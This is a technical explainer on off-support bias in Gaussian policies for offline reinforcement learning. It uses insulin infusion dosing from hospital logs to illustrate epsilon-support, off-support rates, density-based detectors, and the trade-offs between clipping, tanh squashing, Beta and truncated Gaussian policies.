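# Off-support bias in Gaussian policies for continuous control

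## Learning to control from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller from a fixed record of past decisions, with no new trials during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives health care as a natural use, since nobody would let a half-trained program experiment on patients, but hospitals hold many treatment histories. In many such problems the decision is a number on a continuous scale, such as a dose, a steering angle or the torque on a robot's joint, and engineers usually represent the controller with a Gaussian, or bell curve. Because a bell curve never reaches zero, it gives some probability to doses that no pump can deliver and to doses that no clinician in the record ever gave. The resulting errors are called off-support bias.

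### Setting an insulin dose from hospital logs

Many patients in intensive care receive insulin by continuous infusion, and staff adjust the rate as new blood glucose readings come in. In *Insulin4RL*, Frost and Harris (2026) compiled a public dataset of 376,310 such decisions on 12,209 patients at one US institution. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) had already trained a dosing policy on similar records from 5,228 patients in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*. They reported an average dosing error of 0.9 units in internal testing, compared with 1.97 for clinicians.

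The *state*, $s$, is the information available when a decision is due. In Insulin4RL, it is a sequence of up to 400 recent events (laboratory results, drugs, vital signs) that begins with the patient's age, sex and weight. The *action*, $a$, is the change in the infusion rate around a glucose reading, in units per hour, where zero means no change. The *reward*, $r$, is a score for what follows the action. Frost and Harris compute it from the next glucose reading, using a formula that peaks near 112 mg/dL and is negative below about 77 or above about 165.

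A *policy*, $\pi(a|s)$, gives a probability distribution over actions for each state. The *behaviour policy*, $\pi_\beta(a|s)$, is whatever produced the logged actions. A hospital log mixes the actions of cautious and aggressive clinicians, so its behaviour policy may not describe any one clinician's practice. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) deals with this by defining the behaviour policy as the distribution of actions given the state in the dataset, a definition that applies however many people contributed.

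The *Q-value* of an action is the estimated total future reward of taking it now and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In one of their set-ups Frost and Harris use 0.999 per minute, so that a reward an hour away keeps about 94 per cent of its weight. Most algorithms do not add up the whole sum. They use a recursion, in which the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next one:

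$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\,Q^\pi(s',a')\big],\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s').$$

The next state $s'$ comes from the log, but the next action $a'$ comes from the policy being trained and may not appear in the log.

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the decisions in a log. Frost and Harris trained one on clinicians' dose changes, and it missed the actual changes by 0.61 units per hour on average. Offline reinforcement learning aims to do better than the clinicians, so it must sometimes act differently from them. Levine and colleagues describe this task as answering "what if" questions, but most machine-learning tools assume that the future will look like the training data.

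Even a policy that only copies the logged decisions tends to make more mistakes as treatment gets longer. Suppose it errs with probability $p$ in states like those in the log. An early error can bring the patient into a state unlike any logged one, where the error rate is no longer $p$ and further mistakes follow. The best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes over $H$ decisions therefore grows as $H^2p$. The bound would grow only as $Hp$ if training could keep collecting correct answers in the states the policy itself reaches. Insulin4RL averages about 28 decisions per infusion episode, so at an error rate of 1 per cent, $H^2p$ is about 7.6 mistakes and $Hp$ is about 0.28.

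### The Gaussian policy

A Gaussian policy for a single action has the density

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sigma(s)\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad z=\frac{a-\mu(s)}{\sigma(s)},$$

where $z$ is the action's distance from the mean, counted in spreads, and the $\pi$ under the root is the ordinary constant. A neural network takes in the state and puts out two numbers, the mean $\mu(s)$ and the spread $\sigma(s)$. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) puts it, the mean settles which action to favour and the spread how confidently to act. For a patient with a glucose of 220 mg/dL the network might give a mean of +1.5 units per hour and a spread of 0.8, and about 95 per cent of the sampled changes would then fall between −0.1 and +3.1.

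*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) found that the vast majority of continuous-control applications used Gaussian policies. *q-exponential family for policy optimization* (Zhu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) still called them the most common choice, both online and offline. They are popular partly because sampling is easy, requiring only a standard normal draw $z$ to return $\mu+\sigma z$. The Boltzmann-Gibbs policy, whose density is proportional to the exponential of the Q-value, is more principled. But its normalising constant is an integral over all actions that can't be computed in general, so the Gaussian serves as a tractable substitute.

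The gradients, which training needs in order to adjust the network, are just as simple:

$$\frac{\partial \ln\pi}{\partial\mu}=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2},\qquad \frac{\partial \ln\pi}{\partial\sigma}=\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{\sigma^3}-\frac{1}{\sigma}.$$

To make a logged action more likely, training moves the mean towards it, and also increases the standard deviation $\sigma$ if the action lies more than one $\sigma$ from the mean. A known weakness is that the gradients become very large as $\sigma$ shrinks, so a single outlier can change the policy sharply.

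The third attraction matters most offline. Many offline methods fit the policy by raising the log-likelihood, $\ln\pi(a|s)$, of logged actions. Suppose the policy above, with mean 1.5 and spread 0.8, is trained on a dataset that contains a change of +5. The Gaussian's log-likelihood there is about −10.3, which is low but finite, and the gradient pulls the mean upwards. A policy confined to the interval from −1 to +4 gives the same action a density of zero, so its log-likelihood is minus infinity and the calculation fails. In *Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization*, Zhu, Wang and Nagai (2025) identify this failure, which never occurs with a Gaussian, as the obstacle to training bounded policies on logged data.

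A Gaussian policy is convenient because it gives every action a finite log-likelihood. This is also a defect, since the policy must then assign positive density to every action, including absurd ones.

*Truncated Gaussian Policy for Debiased Continuous Control* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also lists as an advantage of the Gaussian that its two parameters make it easy to trade exploration against exploitation. This matters little when the dataset is fixed, because there are no trials in which to explore. Frost and Harris used a discrete policy instead of a Gaussian. It first chooses whether to do nothing, stop the infusion or change the rate, and then picks the size of any change from 14 fixed steps.

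### Support and epsilon-support

The *support* of a distribution is the set of actions to which it gives positive density. *LASER* (2026), a recent offline method, writes it as

$$\operatorname{supp}(p)=\{x \mid p(x)>0\}.$$

The support of a Gaussian policy is the whole number line, whatever the mean and spread. The support of the behaviour policy is the set of changes that clinicians might make for a patient in that state. The strict definition is of little practical use for the behaviour policy, because nobody can tell from a finite log whether clinicians never take an action or take it once in a million cases.

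Researchers therefore work with a threshold. The *epsilon-support* is the set of actions whose density under the behaviour policy exceeds a chosen $\epsilon$:

$$C_\epsilon(s)=\{a \mid \pi_\beta(a|s)>\epsilon\}.$$

*Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this definition. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) justifies it on the practical ground that actions with zero or very small probability rarely appear in the dataset. Choosing the threshold takes judgement, and its value depends on the units, because a density is a probability per unit of action. Expressing the infusion rates in units per minute instead changes every density by a factor of 60. Applying the threshold also requires an estimate of the behaviour policy.

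In the insulin data, clinicians change infusion rates in round steps, and Frost and Harris could reproduce the logged changes with an average error of only 0.017 units from 14 values: 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units per hour, up or down. A change of +2.5 is therefore nearly absent from the log, although +2 and +3 are both common. This gap is of little concern, because the effect of +2.5 very likely lies between the effects of +2 and +3. A gap between no change and +5 would be more serious. An off-support action lacks direct evidence, and how dangerous it is depends on how far away the nearest evidence lies. Actions inside the support are not necessarily good either, because a policy that stays close to its data can inherit the biases of whoever collected them, as *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) acknowledges.

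### Two meanings of off-support bias

People use "off-support bias" for two different faults. The first is placing probability on *out-of-range actions*, which lie beyond the limits set by the device or the rules, regardless of what the data contain. The second is placing probability where the log has no data, on *off-support actions*, which lie outside the support, or epsilon-support, of the behaviour policy in the given state.

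An action can be out of range but inside the data's support, or within range but off-support. Frost and Harris deleted insulin changes of more than 5.5 units per hour as outliers, to keep models within a safer range. Suppose a ward adopts the same figure as its limit. The uncleaned hospital record did contain larger changes, and if clinicians often added 7 units per hour for patients with extremely high glucose, the limit would forbid +7 in that state even though it is well inside the support and there is evidence about its effects. For a patient whose glucose is 80 mg/dL and falling, the limit would allow a change of +5 and the pump would deliver it. But clinicians do not raise insulin for such a patient, so the log has no example of that action.

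The size of the out-of-range fault is easy to calculate. With a lower limit $l$, an upper limit $u$ and $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution of the standard normal, the Gaussian's probability outside the range is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{l-\mu}{\sigma}\right)+1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

If an insulin infusion is running at 1 unit per hour, the rate can fall by at most 1 unit per hour. A Gaussian policy that chooses the change in rate, with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, puts 31 per cent of its probability on reductions that would need a negative flow of insulin. The engineer can't use the same calculation to find how much probability falls on actions missing from the dataset, because the engineer isn't given the boundaries of the data.

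Li, Zhou and Zhu (2023) introduced the term "off-support bias" in *Quasi-optimal Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions*, where they propose an algorithm, motivated by medical dosing, that gives most actions zero probability. They use the term for cases where the true action space is bounded, as with a limited steering angle or a dose under a safety constraint, but the Gaussian gives probability to actions outside the boundary. Chou, Maturana and Scherer (2017), whom they cite, had already argued in *Improving Stochastic Policy Gradients in Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that physical limits on actions bias the standard Gaussian policy. They proposed replacing it with the Beta distribution, which is defined on a finite interval. Lee and colleagues have since continued this line of work under the name "boundary action bias".

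The experiments of Li and colleagues show how "off-support" acquired its second meaning. In two of their simulated treatment problems, the permitted doses run from 0 to 1 and the logged doses are uniform over that interval, so "out of range" and "absent from the log" describe the same actions. In the other two, any real number is a permitted dose but the log covers only −100 to 100, so doses beyond 100 in either direction are off-support without being out of range. Their theory assumes a behaviour policy with positive density on every action in every state, which rules out the missing-data problem, but hospital logs do not satisfy this assumption.

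Li and colleagues also criticize how most methods for continuous control choose the *policy class*, the family of distributions available to training. These methods fix the family before seeing the data. If no member matches the distribution that the policy ought to represent, the class is *misspecified*, which adds another bias. More data will not remove this bias, because even the best member of the family has the wrong shape. *ISEP* (2026) gives the example of two safe regions in dangerous surroundings, where a single Gaussian stretched over both puts much of its probability between them. Cutting the Gaussian off at the device limits would not help, because the gap between the regions lies within those limits. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the practical version of Li and colleagues' own algorithm, which models the Q-value as a quadratic function of the action and so assumes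 a single peak before seeing the data.

An off-support action can do harm because nobody has observed its effect on a patient in that state, so its learned Q-value is extrapolated from other actions and other patients. Some of these estimates are too high, and training that favours high Q-values steers the policy towards those actions, which *LASER* treats as a primary challenge of the field. Because Q-values are learned recursively, an inflated value for the next dose also inflates the value of the dose before it. Trying the action online would expose the error, but offline learning doesn't allow this. Evaluation on the same log may also miss it, since Frost and Harris warn that their own method for estimating a policy's return from the data can extrapolate wrongly.

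Anyone training a Gaussian policy to dose patients, or deciding whether a ward may use one, should first measure how much of its probability falls outside the data. Device limits come next, because the engineer knows them exactly and can choose between clipping, squashing and truncation to enforce them. The third step is to examine the fit, since one Gaussian may have to represent several ways of treating the same patient. The fourth is to examine value learning, where wrong guesses about actions outside the data distort the policy. If the Gaussian still fails, the alternatives include distributions that give most actions zero probability, and diffusion and flow policies, which can represent several peaks. The chosen policy needs testing before it is used to dose patients.

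## Measuring how far a policy leaves its data

The *off-support rate* is the share of a policy's sampled actions whose density under the behaviour policy falls below a threshold, epsilon. An engineer can compute it from the log before deploying the policy, given an estimate of the behaviour policy's density in each state, a value for epsilon and a sample of the policy's actions.

### Estimating the density

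The engineer first splits the log by patient, fits a density model to one part and keeps the rest for setting and checking epsilon. Splitting by decision instead would make new actions look better covered than they are, because successive doses for one patient tend to be similar.

A kernel density estimate places a small bump on every logged action and gives more weight to actions from similar states:

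$$\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)=\frac{\sum_i K_h(s-s_i)\,K_b(a-a_i)}{\sum_i K_h(s-s_i)}.$$

Here $K$ is a bell-shaped function whose width is $h$ for states and $b$ for actions. Weighting by state is essential because, as *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) points out, an action can be off-support in one state and common elsewhere in the dataset. The width $b$ determines what counts as a gap. The insulin log, for example, has a gap at +2.5, between the common changes of +2 and +3. The estimated density there is practically zero with $b=0.05$ but about as high as at +2 with $b=0.5$. The wider setting makes more sense here because the gap is harmless.

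Nearest-neighbour methods measure the distance from a proposed state and action to the closest logged pair, without estimating a density. They need no training, but someone has to decide how many mg/dL of glucose count as the same distance as one unit of insulin. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) write in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* that distance-based methods have performed less well than other approaches.

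The remaining option is a generative model, a neural network that learns to produce actions like those in the log. Variational autoencoders and diffusion models provide only a bound on the density or a substitute score. Flow models provide a density. *ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow model with bounded input noise to approximate the support directly.

### Counting the policy's off-support actions

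With a density model and an epsilon in hand, the engineer takes $N$ held-out states, draws $M$ actions from the policy in each, and counts:

$$\hat\rho=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{\hat\pi_\beta(a_{ij}|s_i)<\epsilon\},\qquad a_{ij}\sim\pi(\cdot|s_i).$$

If the ward intends to use only the mean of the Gaussian, the mean is the action to check.

Suppose that for one kind of patient, half the clinicians keep the infusion rate about the same and half raise it by about 3 units per hour, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group. With epsilon set to about 0.024, 1 per cent of logged actions fall below the threshold, and the epsilon-support contains all changes within 0.77 of 0 or 3. A Gaussian fitted to these data has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.53. Its off-support rate is about 50 per cent, with nearly three-quarters of that in the gap between the two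 ranges.

The rate has an exact counterpart for finite lists of actions, such as films to recommend. In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) defined the *support divergence* as the probability, averaged over situations, that a policy picks an action the logging policy never takes. They studied algorithms that estimate what a new policy would earn by reweighting logged rewards, so an action missing from the log adds nothing to the estimate, whatever its true reward. They proved that, even with unlimited data, the algorithm can therefore return a policy worse than the best one by the full range of rewards multiplied by the largest support divergence in the policy class. In their example, rewards run from −1 to 0, and a support divergence of 0.6 leads the algorithm to return a policy worth −0.7 when the class contains one worth −0.1.

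### Choosing epsilon

An off-support rate means little without a base rate. If the engineer sets epsilon at the 1 per cent quantile of the model's density at held-out logged actions, about 1 per cent of the clinicians' own new decisions will fall below it. A policy with an off-support rate of 12 per cent then leaves the data about twelve times as often as the clinicians do. Using the fitting data instead would set epsilon too high, because the model has a bump on each of those actions, and more than 1 per cent of new clinical decisions would fall below it.

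With $n$ held-out actions, the engineer can set epsilon to the $k$-th lowest density, where $k$ is $0.01(n+1)$ rounded down. A new logged action then falls below epsilon with probability at most 1 per cent, if it is exchangeable with the held-out ones. This rule comes from conformal prediction and needs at least 99 held-out actions. It gives no guarantee about how many off-support actions the check will miss. Xu and colleagues use the same principle to limit false alarms in robot monitors.

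The 1 per cent is also an average over all patients. In states where clinicians' doses vary widely, the density is low everywhere, so a single epsilon may flag a tenth of ordinary doses. The engineer should therefore compute the base rate separately for important groups of patients.

Researchers who use epsilon inside a training algorithm often choose it differently. In *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Park and colleagues (2026) propose setting it to either the lowest density of any action in the dataset or a value recomputed for each training batch. They recommend the first for data with many states and little variety of action, and the second for the opposite case. The minimum is a fragile standard for measurement because one charting error can lower it for every patient.

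Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, tune the threshold to each task. On most tasks it flags the worst-scoring 1 per cent of training actions, but on some it flags 20 per cent and on one 40 per cent. This may help training, but it makes off-support rates hard to compare. For instance, they found that policies trained on a mixture of expert and mediocre running data chose off-support actions more often than policies trained on mediocre data alone, and attributed this to the narrow range of expert behaviour. But the threshold flags 20 per cent of logged actions in the mixed dataset and 1 per cent in the mediocre one, so it may account for part of the difference.

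### Gaps that a check can miss

The density model has to treat the action dimensions jointly, because checking each one separately fails to flag combinations that never occur in the data. Suppose a robot carries a tray with two arms, and both arms receive the same torque in every logged action, so that $a_1=a_2$, with values from −1 to 1. The action (1, −1) tips the tray, even though each torque is within its logged range. If a policy chose the two torques independently and uniformly from that range, they would differ by more than 0.1 in about 90 per cent of its actions, and range checks on each torque would pass all of them.

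Small datasets can miss regions of the action space by chance. If clinicians use a region 0.1 per cent of the time, the probability that it never appears in 1,200 independent decisions is $0.999^{1200}$, or about 30 per cent. Reducing this to 5 per cent takes about 3,000 decisions. Only decisions in similar states count towards these totals, so even a log as large as Insulin4RL may include just a few hundred for an unusual kind of patient. To learn whether clinicians deliberately avoid a missing region, the engineer has to ask them.

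A Gaussian density model misses the gaps in the data that the engineer is looking for. In the example with two habits, a Gaussian model of the log gives its highest density to +1.5, which no clinician chose. With epsilon again at the 1 per cent quantile, it would put the Gaussian policy's off-support rate at 15 per cent instead of 50, because the model treats every action between the habits as covered. Chae and colleagues show the same failure in two dimensions, where a Gaussian fitted to four separate clusters peaked in the empty centre.

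More flexible models can fail too. The variational autoencoder in that experiment found the four clusters, but its density bound differed greatly from the true density. A diffusion model with 50 steps produced good samples, but its bound barely separated the clusters. Realistic samples therefore don't show that a model's density scores are accurate.

Estimates also become less reliable as the number of dimensions grows. If data fill a cube evenly, a smaller cube that holds 1 per cent of them needs sides 10 per cent as long in two dimensions, 72 per cent in 14 and 94 per cent in 73. In the higher dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours are therefore spread across almost the full range of the data. Such sizes are realistic, since *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (Tumay, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses inputs of 14, 23 and 73 dimensions. Real data usually occupy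 a small part of the cube, which makes the problem milder, but nobody knows in advance by how much.

### How well detectors work on control data

Wang and colleagues tested a diffusion model as a detector of off-support actions. The detector adds noise to an action, uses the model to restore it given the state, and measures how far the result is from the original. The model learned to restore logged actions, so a large error suggests that an action is unfamiliar. They took 5,000 state-action pairs from D4RL, a standard collection of simulated control data, and made a copy of each with Gaussian noise added to the action. With the threshold at the 99th percentile of error, the detector flagged 43 of the 5,000 logged actions, close to the intended 1 per cent. It flagged 58 per cent of the altered actions at a noise scale of 0.5, 97 per cent at 1 and all at 5.

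The last figure is less impressive than it looks because a simple limit check would catch most actions perturbed with noise of scale 5. Motor commands in D4RL's walking and running tasks lie between −1 and 1, and noise that large pushes most actions far outside that range. The result at 0.5 is more informative, though some of the "missed" actions may have landed in regions the data covers well, in which case it was correct not to flag them.

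That result also shows why the usual summary score, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), is a poor guide. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered action scores worse than a randomly chosen logged one. It was 0.96 at the noise scale where the detector missed 42 per cent of altered actions. AUROC can be high despite those misses because it measures ranking over all possible thresholds, while an off-support rate depends on the single threshold chosen.

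An engineer who knows the detector's error rates can correct for them. If it flags a share $f$ of covered actions and a share $c$ of off-support ones, then an observed rate $\hat\rho$ implies a true rate of

$$\rho=\frac{\hat\rho-f}{c-f}.$$

With $f=0.0086$ and $c=0.58$, an observed rate of 12 per cent implies a true rate of about 20 per cent. The correction is only as accurate as the value used for $c$, which depends on how far the policy's off-support actions lie from the data.

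Tumay and colleagues compared five kinds of density model on 17,865 medical samples from 379 patients on a mechanical heart pump, and on three D4RL datasets. They removed between 22 and 27.5 per cent of the samples from each D4RL dataset to imitate sparse records. They created unfamiliar examples by shifting states and actions together, and set each threshold at the 1st percentile of validation scores.

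No model was best on every dataset. A continuous flow was best on the heart-pump data, where the others came close. A variational autoencoder was best on one robot task, and another type of flow was best on the other two. On the robot tasks, the kernel estimate ranked examples well but classified them little better than chance because its threshold was badly placed. The continuous flow accepted only about half of the familiar robot samples, although its threshold should have rejected only 1 per cent of them. The familiar samples came from only five randomly chosen trajectories per dataset, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Even so, the discrepancy is a good reason to set aside a third part of the log and confirm the base rate on it before measuring any policy.

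Diffusion gave the weakest ranking on the robot tasks, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. But the two groups scored actions differently, and the choice of score seems to matter at least as much as the choice of model. Tumay and colleagues approximated a density bound from a subset of the diffusion steps, and they name this approximation as a possible cause of the poor result. Wang and colleagues used the restoration error for the action alone. In a synthetic test where they knew the true density, that error correlated at 0.97 with the negative log-density. On robot data the correlation was 0.78, measured against a variational autoencoder, which is an imperfect reference.

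Both groups made their unfamiliar examples with random noise. Training pulls a policy's off-support actions towards high estimated Q-values, so tests on random noise can't show how well a detector would catch them. A better test for a dosing policy would remove a known group of decisions from the log, refit the density model and count how many of the removed actions it flags.

### Unfamiliar states

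The off-support rate has a clear meaning only in states similar to those in the log. In an unfamiliar state, the log covers no actions. The weights $K_h(s-s_i)$ are all close to zero, so the kernel formula divides one tiny number by another. A neural density model still returns a number, but no nearby data supports it. The engineer should therefore check the state first, report the share of unfamiliar states, and compute the off-support rate over the rest. A single joint density over states and actions, like the one Tumay and colleagues use, does not distinguish unfamiliar states from off-support actions. Wang and colleagues train a separate detector for each.

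*Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways a policy can end up in an unfamiliar state: it may take an off-support action, the environment may produce an unusual start or an unlikely transition, or an outside disturbance may change the state. In the first case, an unfamiliar action leads to an unfamiliar state. For example, if a policy adds 5 units per hour for a patient whose glucose is already falling, the next reading may show very low glucose together with a high infusion rate. If the log has no such combination, training never shaped the policy's response to it, and the next dose may take the patient even further from the data.

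Even when few actions are off-support, many episodes can contain one. If 5 per cent of a policy's actions are off-support, independently of one another, then 76 per cent of 28-decision infusion episodes will contain at least one. For clinicians' episodes, at the base rate of 1 per cent, the same calculation gives 25 per cent.

The bound of $H^2p$ for a copied policy limits the number of mistakes, but small errors can also grow in size. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, even in systems that look harmless. A deviation that grew by 20 per cent at each step would be about 165 times as large after 28 steps. When the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from a fixed set of demonstrations can rule out exponential growth. But the paper also proves that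 plain copying avoids the problem if the expert data are spread widely enough. A log that includes patients who drifted off course and recovered is therefore more useful than its size suggests.

The clinicians' decisions produced the held-out states in the log, so those states can't show where the policy would lead. To measure state coverage, the engineer has to run the policy in a simulator, or in a model of the patient learned from the log, and check which states it reaches. A learned model is least reliable in the states that the log doesn't cover, which are the ones this check is meant to find. Wang and colleagues use a learned model to judge where off-support actions lead. When they replaced it with versions from early in its training, the resulting policies got worse, and on one dataset they did worse than policies trained without any such judgement.

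Some methods train the policy to return to familiar states. Mao and colleagues add noise to a logged state $s$ to get a nearby state $\hat s$, and use a learned model $M$ to predict where the policy's action leads from there. They reward the policy when that prediction matches the state $s'$ that followed $s$ in the log:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e^{\alpha V(s')}}{e^{\alpha V(s)}}\,\ln M\big(s'\,|\,\hat s,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)\right].$$

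$V$ is the estimated future reward from a state, and a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to transitions that improve it. Earlier methods steered towards logged states regardless of their value, which is a poor goal when the log contains many patients whose condition was badly controlled. On a simulated running task, the policy trained with this weighting stayed almost entirely within the logged states, while two standard offline methods entered states of very low value. *RAD* (2025) instead searches the dataset for nearby states on high-return trajectories and plans a route to them.

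This kind of correction works only from states near the logged data, because adding a little noise to them doesn't produce a patient with an unrecorded complication. Some unfamiliar states also don't need correcting. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) found that robots often cope with novel scenes, so their monitor raises an alarm only if the observations stay unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are also unusually scattered. This test alone would be too lenient for insulin dosing, because a Gaussian policy with a small spread can propose nearly the same dose every time even when it is far from the data.

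## Handling action limits: clipping, squashing and truncation

Measuring off-support actions requires estimating a density, but the probability of out-of-range actions can be calculated exactly from the limits, $l$ and $u$, and the policy's mean and spread, using the formula given earlier. For example, if a steering command must lie between −1 and 1 and the policy has a spread of 0.5, 4.6 per cent of sampled commands are out of range when the mean is 0, and 50 per cent are when the mean is at either limit. Reducing the spread solves the problem only while the mean is inside the limits. With the mean at 3, at least 84 per cent of samples are out of range whatever the spread.

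The share of invalid actions grows quickly with the number of dimensions, because a single out-of-range coordinate makes the whole action invalid. In ten independent dimensions with mean 0, 37 per cent of actions have at least one coordinate out of range. Lee and colleagues tested policies on a simulated humanoid with 61 action dimensions, for which the same calculation gives 94 per cent.

### Clipping

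Clipping, the simplest remedy, replaces each out-of-range action with the nearest limit. In the earlier example, the insulin infusion runs at 1 unit per hour, and the policy's changes have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Clipping turns every impossible reduction into a cut of exactly 1, so the pump stops in 31 per cent of decisions. The average change becomes −0.30 instead of −0.5.

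A clipped Gaussian is a bell curve with a spike of probability at each limit, so it can have several peaks even though the original Gaussian has one, as Fujita and Maeda (2018) note in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*. The spikes are sometimes useful. For example, stopping an infusion is a distinct clinical decision, but a smooth density gives zero probability to a rate of exactly zero. However, the mean and spread set the size of the spike only indirectly, so the pump may stop more often than the engineer intended.

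### Squashing with tanh

A squashed Gaussian passes a sample $x$ through the tanh function, so that $a=\tanh x$ always lies between −1 and 1. Rescaling then fits it to other limits. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) calls this the most commonly used action distribution in continuous control. Its log-density has an extra term:

$$\ln\pi(a|s)=\ln\mathcal N(x;\mu,\sigma^2)-\ln(1-\tanh^2x).$$

The term accounts for the higher density near the limits, where tanh is flat and packs a broad range of inputs into a narrow range of actions. Leaving the term out is a common bug, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

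Squashing also changes the policy's shape. A squashed Gaussian with mean 0 has two peaks once the standard deviation of $x$ exceeds 0.71. At a standard deviation of 1, the peaks are at ±0.96, and the density there is nearly twice the density at 0. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) separates the latent action $x$ from the executed action $a$, and calculates that $a$ falls in the outer 5 per cent at either end of its range when $x$ is beyond ±1.47. At a standard deviation of 3, 62 per cent of actions fall in these outer regions. An engineer who widens the Gaussian to get more varied behaviour may therefore get mostly extreme actions.

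Learning also slows near the limits. The slope of tanh is $1-a^2$, so at an action of 0.99 a small change in $x$ moves the action by only 2 per cent of that change. *FastDSAC* (2026) gives this as a reason for using an unsquashed Gaussian with a bounded mean. In *Beyond Distributions*, Lin (2025) tested soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular online method that uses squashing, on a simulated running task and observed actions clustering in the flat region of tanh in about 40 per cent of training steps. Clipping can be worse. *Wasserstein Proximal Policy Gradient* (2026) reports that hard clipping blocked exploration and gradients in policies driven by many random inputs, and often made training fail.

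Fitting a squashed Gaussian to a fixed log of actions is also difficult because training has to recover $x=\operatorname{atanh}a$, which has no finite value when an action is exactly at the limit. The engineer must replace 1 with a slightly smaller number, and this arbitrary choice affects the fit, since atanh of 0.999 is 3.8 and atanh of 0.999999 is 7.3. Suppose one logged steering command in ten is 1 and the rest are 0. The best-fitting mean of $x$ is then 0.38 if 1 is replaced with 0.999, and 0.73 if it is replaced with 0.999999. If the car executes the squashed mean, it steers at 0.36 in the first case and 0.62 in the second.

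A different squashing function reduces this effect but does not remove it. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) compares tanh with the error function, erf, which approaches its limits faster. With erf, the same two cut-offs give steering commands of 0.26 and 0.38. The textbook's code adds a small constant inside the logarithm of the correction term, which prevents a logarithm of zero but does not make $x$ finite.

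Logs often contain actions at the limit, for example when a clinician stops an infusion. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, recorded a simulated driver that used a clipped Gaussian policy. In the drive they analysed, about 73 per cent of the sampled actions were out of range and were clipped, so the dataset contains many commands at exactly −1 or 1.

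### Beta and truncated Gaussian policies

The Beta distribution has no probability outside its limits in the first place. For an action rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its density is

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{a^{\alpha-1}(1-a)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the normalising constant and the network puts out $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Engineers usually keep both above 1 so that the density has a single peak. *SOMA* (2026), a system in which a four-legged robot manipulates stacks of objects, uses a Beta policy on the grounds that clipping piles up probability at the limits and weakens the gradients there.

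Beta policies are harder to train with some algorithms. A Gaussian sample is $\mu+\sigma z$, so SAC can differentiate it with respect to the mean and spread. A Beta sample has no simple formula like this, and *Soft Actor-Critic with Beta Policy via Implicit Reparameterization Gradients* (2024) uses implicit reparameterization to obtain the gradient. Logged actions exactly at a limit are also a problem for the Beta, as they are for the squashed Gaussian. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ exceed 1, the Beta density is zero at both limits, so these actions have a log-likelihood of minus infinity.

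A truncated Gaussian removes the tails beyond the limits, whose total probability is $M$, and scales up what remains:

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{1}{1-M}\cdot\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad l\le a\le u.$$

A truncated Gaussian has positive, finite density at the action limits, so it can fit logged actions there without a cut-off. As with any bounded policy, training still fails if the log contains an action beyond the limits, so the engineer has to remove such records or widen the limits.

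Truncation shifts the average action inwards. In the insulin example, the most likely change remains −0.5, but the average is almost 0, so a policy that appears to reduce the infusion leaves it almost unchanged on average. The policy also never stops the pump completely, because no single value has positive probability.

*Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) compared truncated and squashed Gaussians in SAC on four difficult simulated tasks with dogs and humanoids, with five runs of each. The truncated version was much more stable. The squashed version collapsed when it also had to learn a parameter linked to the policy's required randomness, and this parameter grew explosively as actions approached the limits.

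### Does clipping bias the policy gradient?

Policy-gradient methods, which are mostly online, improve a policy by averaging $\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q(s,a)$ over sampled actions, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. If a sample exceeds $u$, the device executes $u$, and the reward that follows reflects $Q(s,u)$. Chou and colleagues argued that this biases the gradient. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2021) reproduce the derivation in *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution*. The upper limit contributes an error of

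$$\mathbb E_s\left[\int_u^\infty \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a|s)\,\big[Q(s,u)-Q(s,a)\big]\,da\right],$$

and the lower limit contributes a matching term. Both vanish for a Beta policy, which has no probability beyond the limits.

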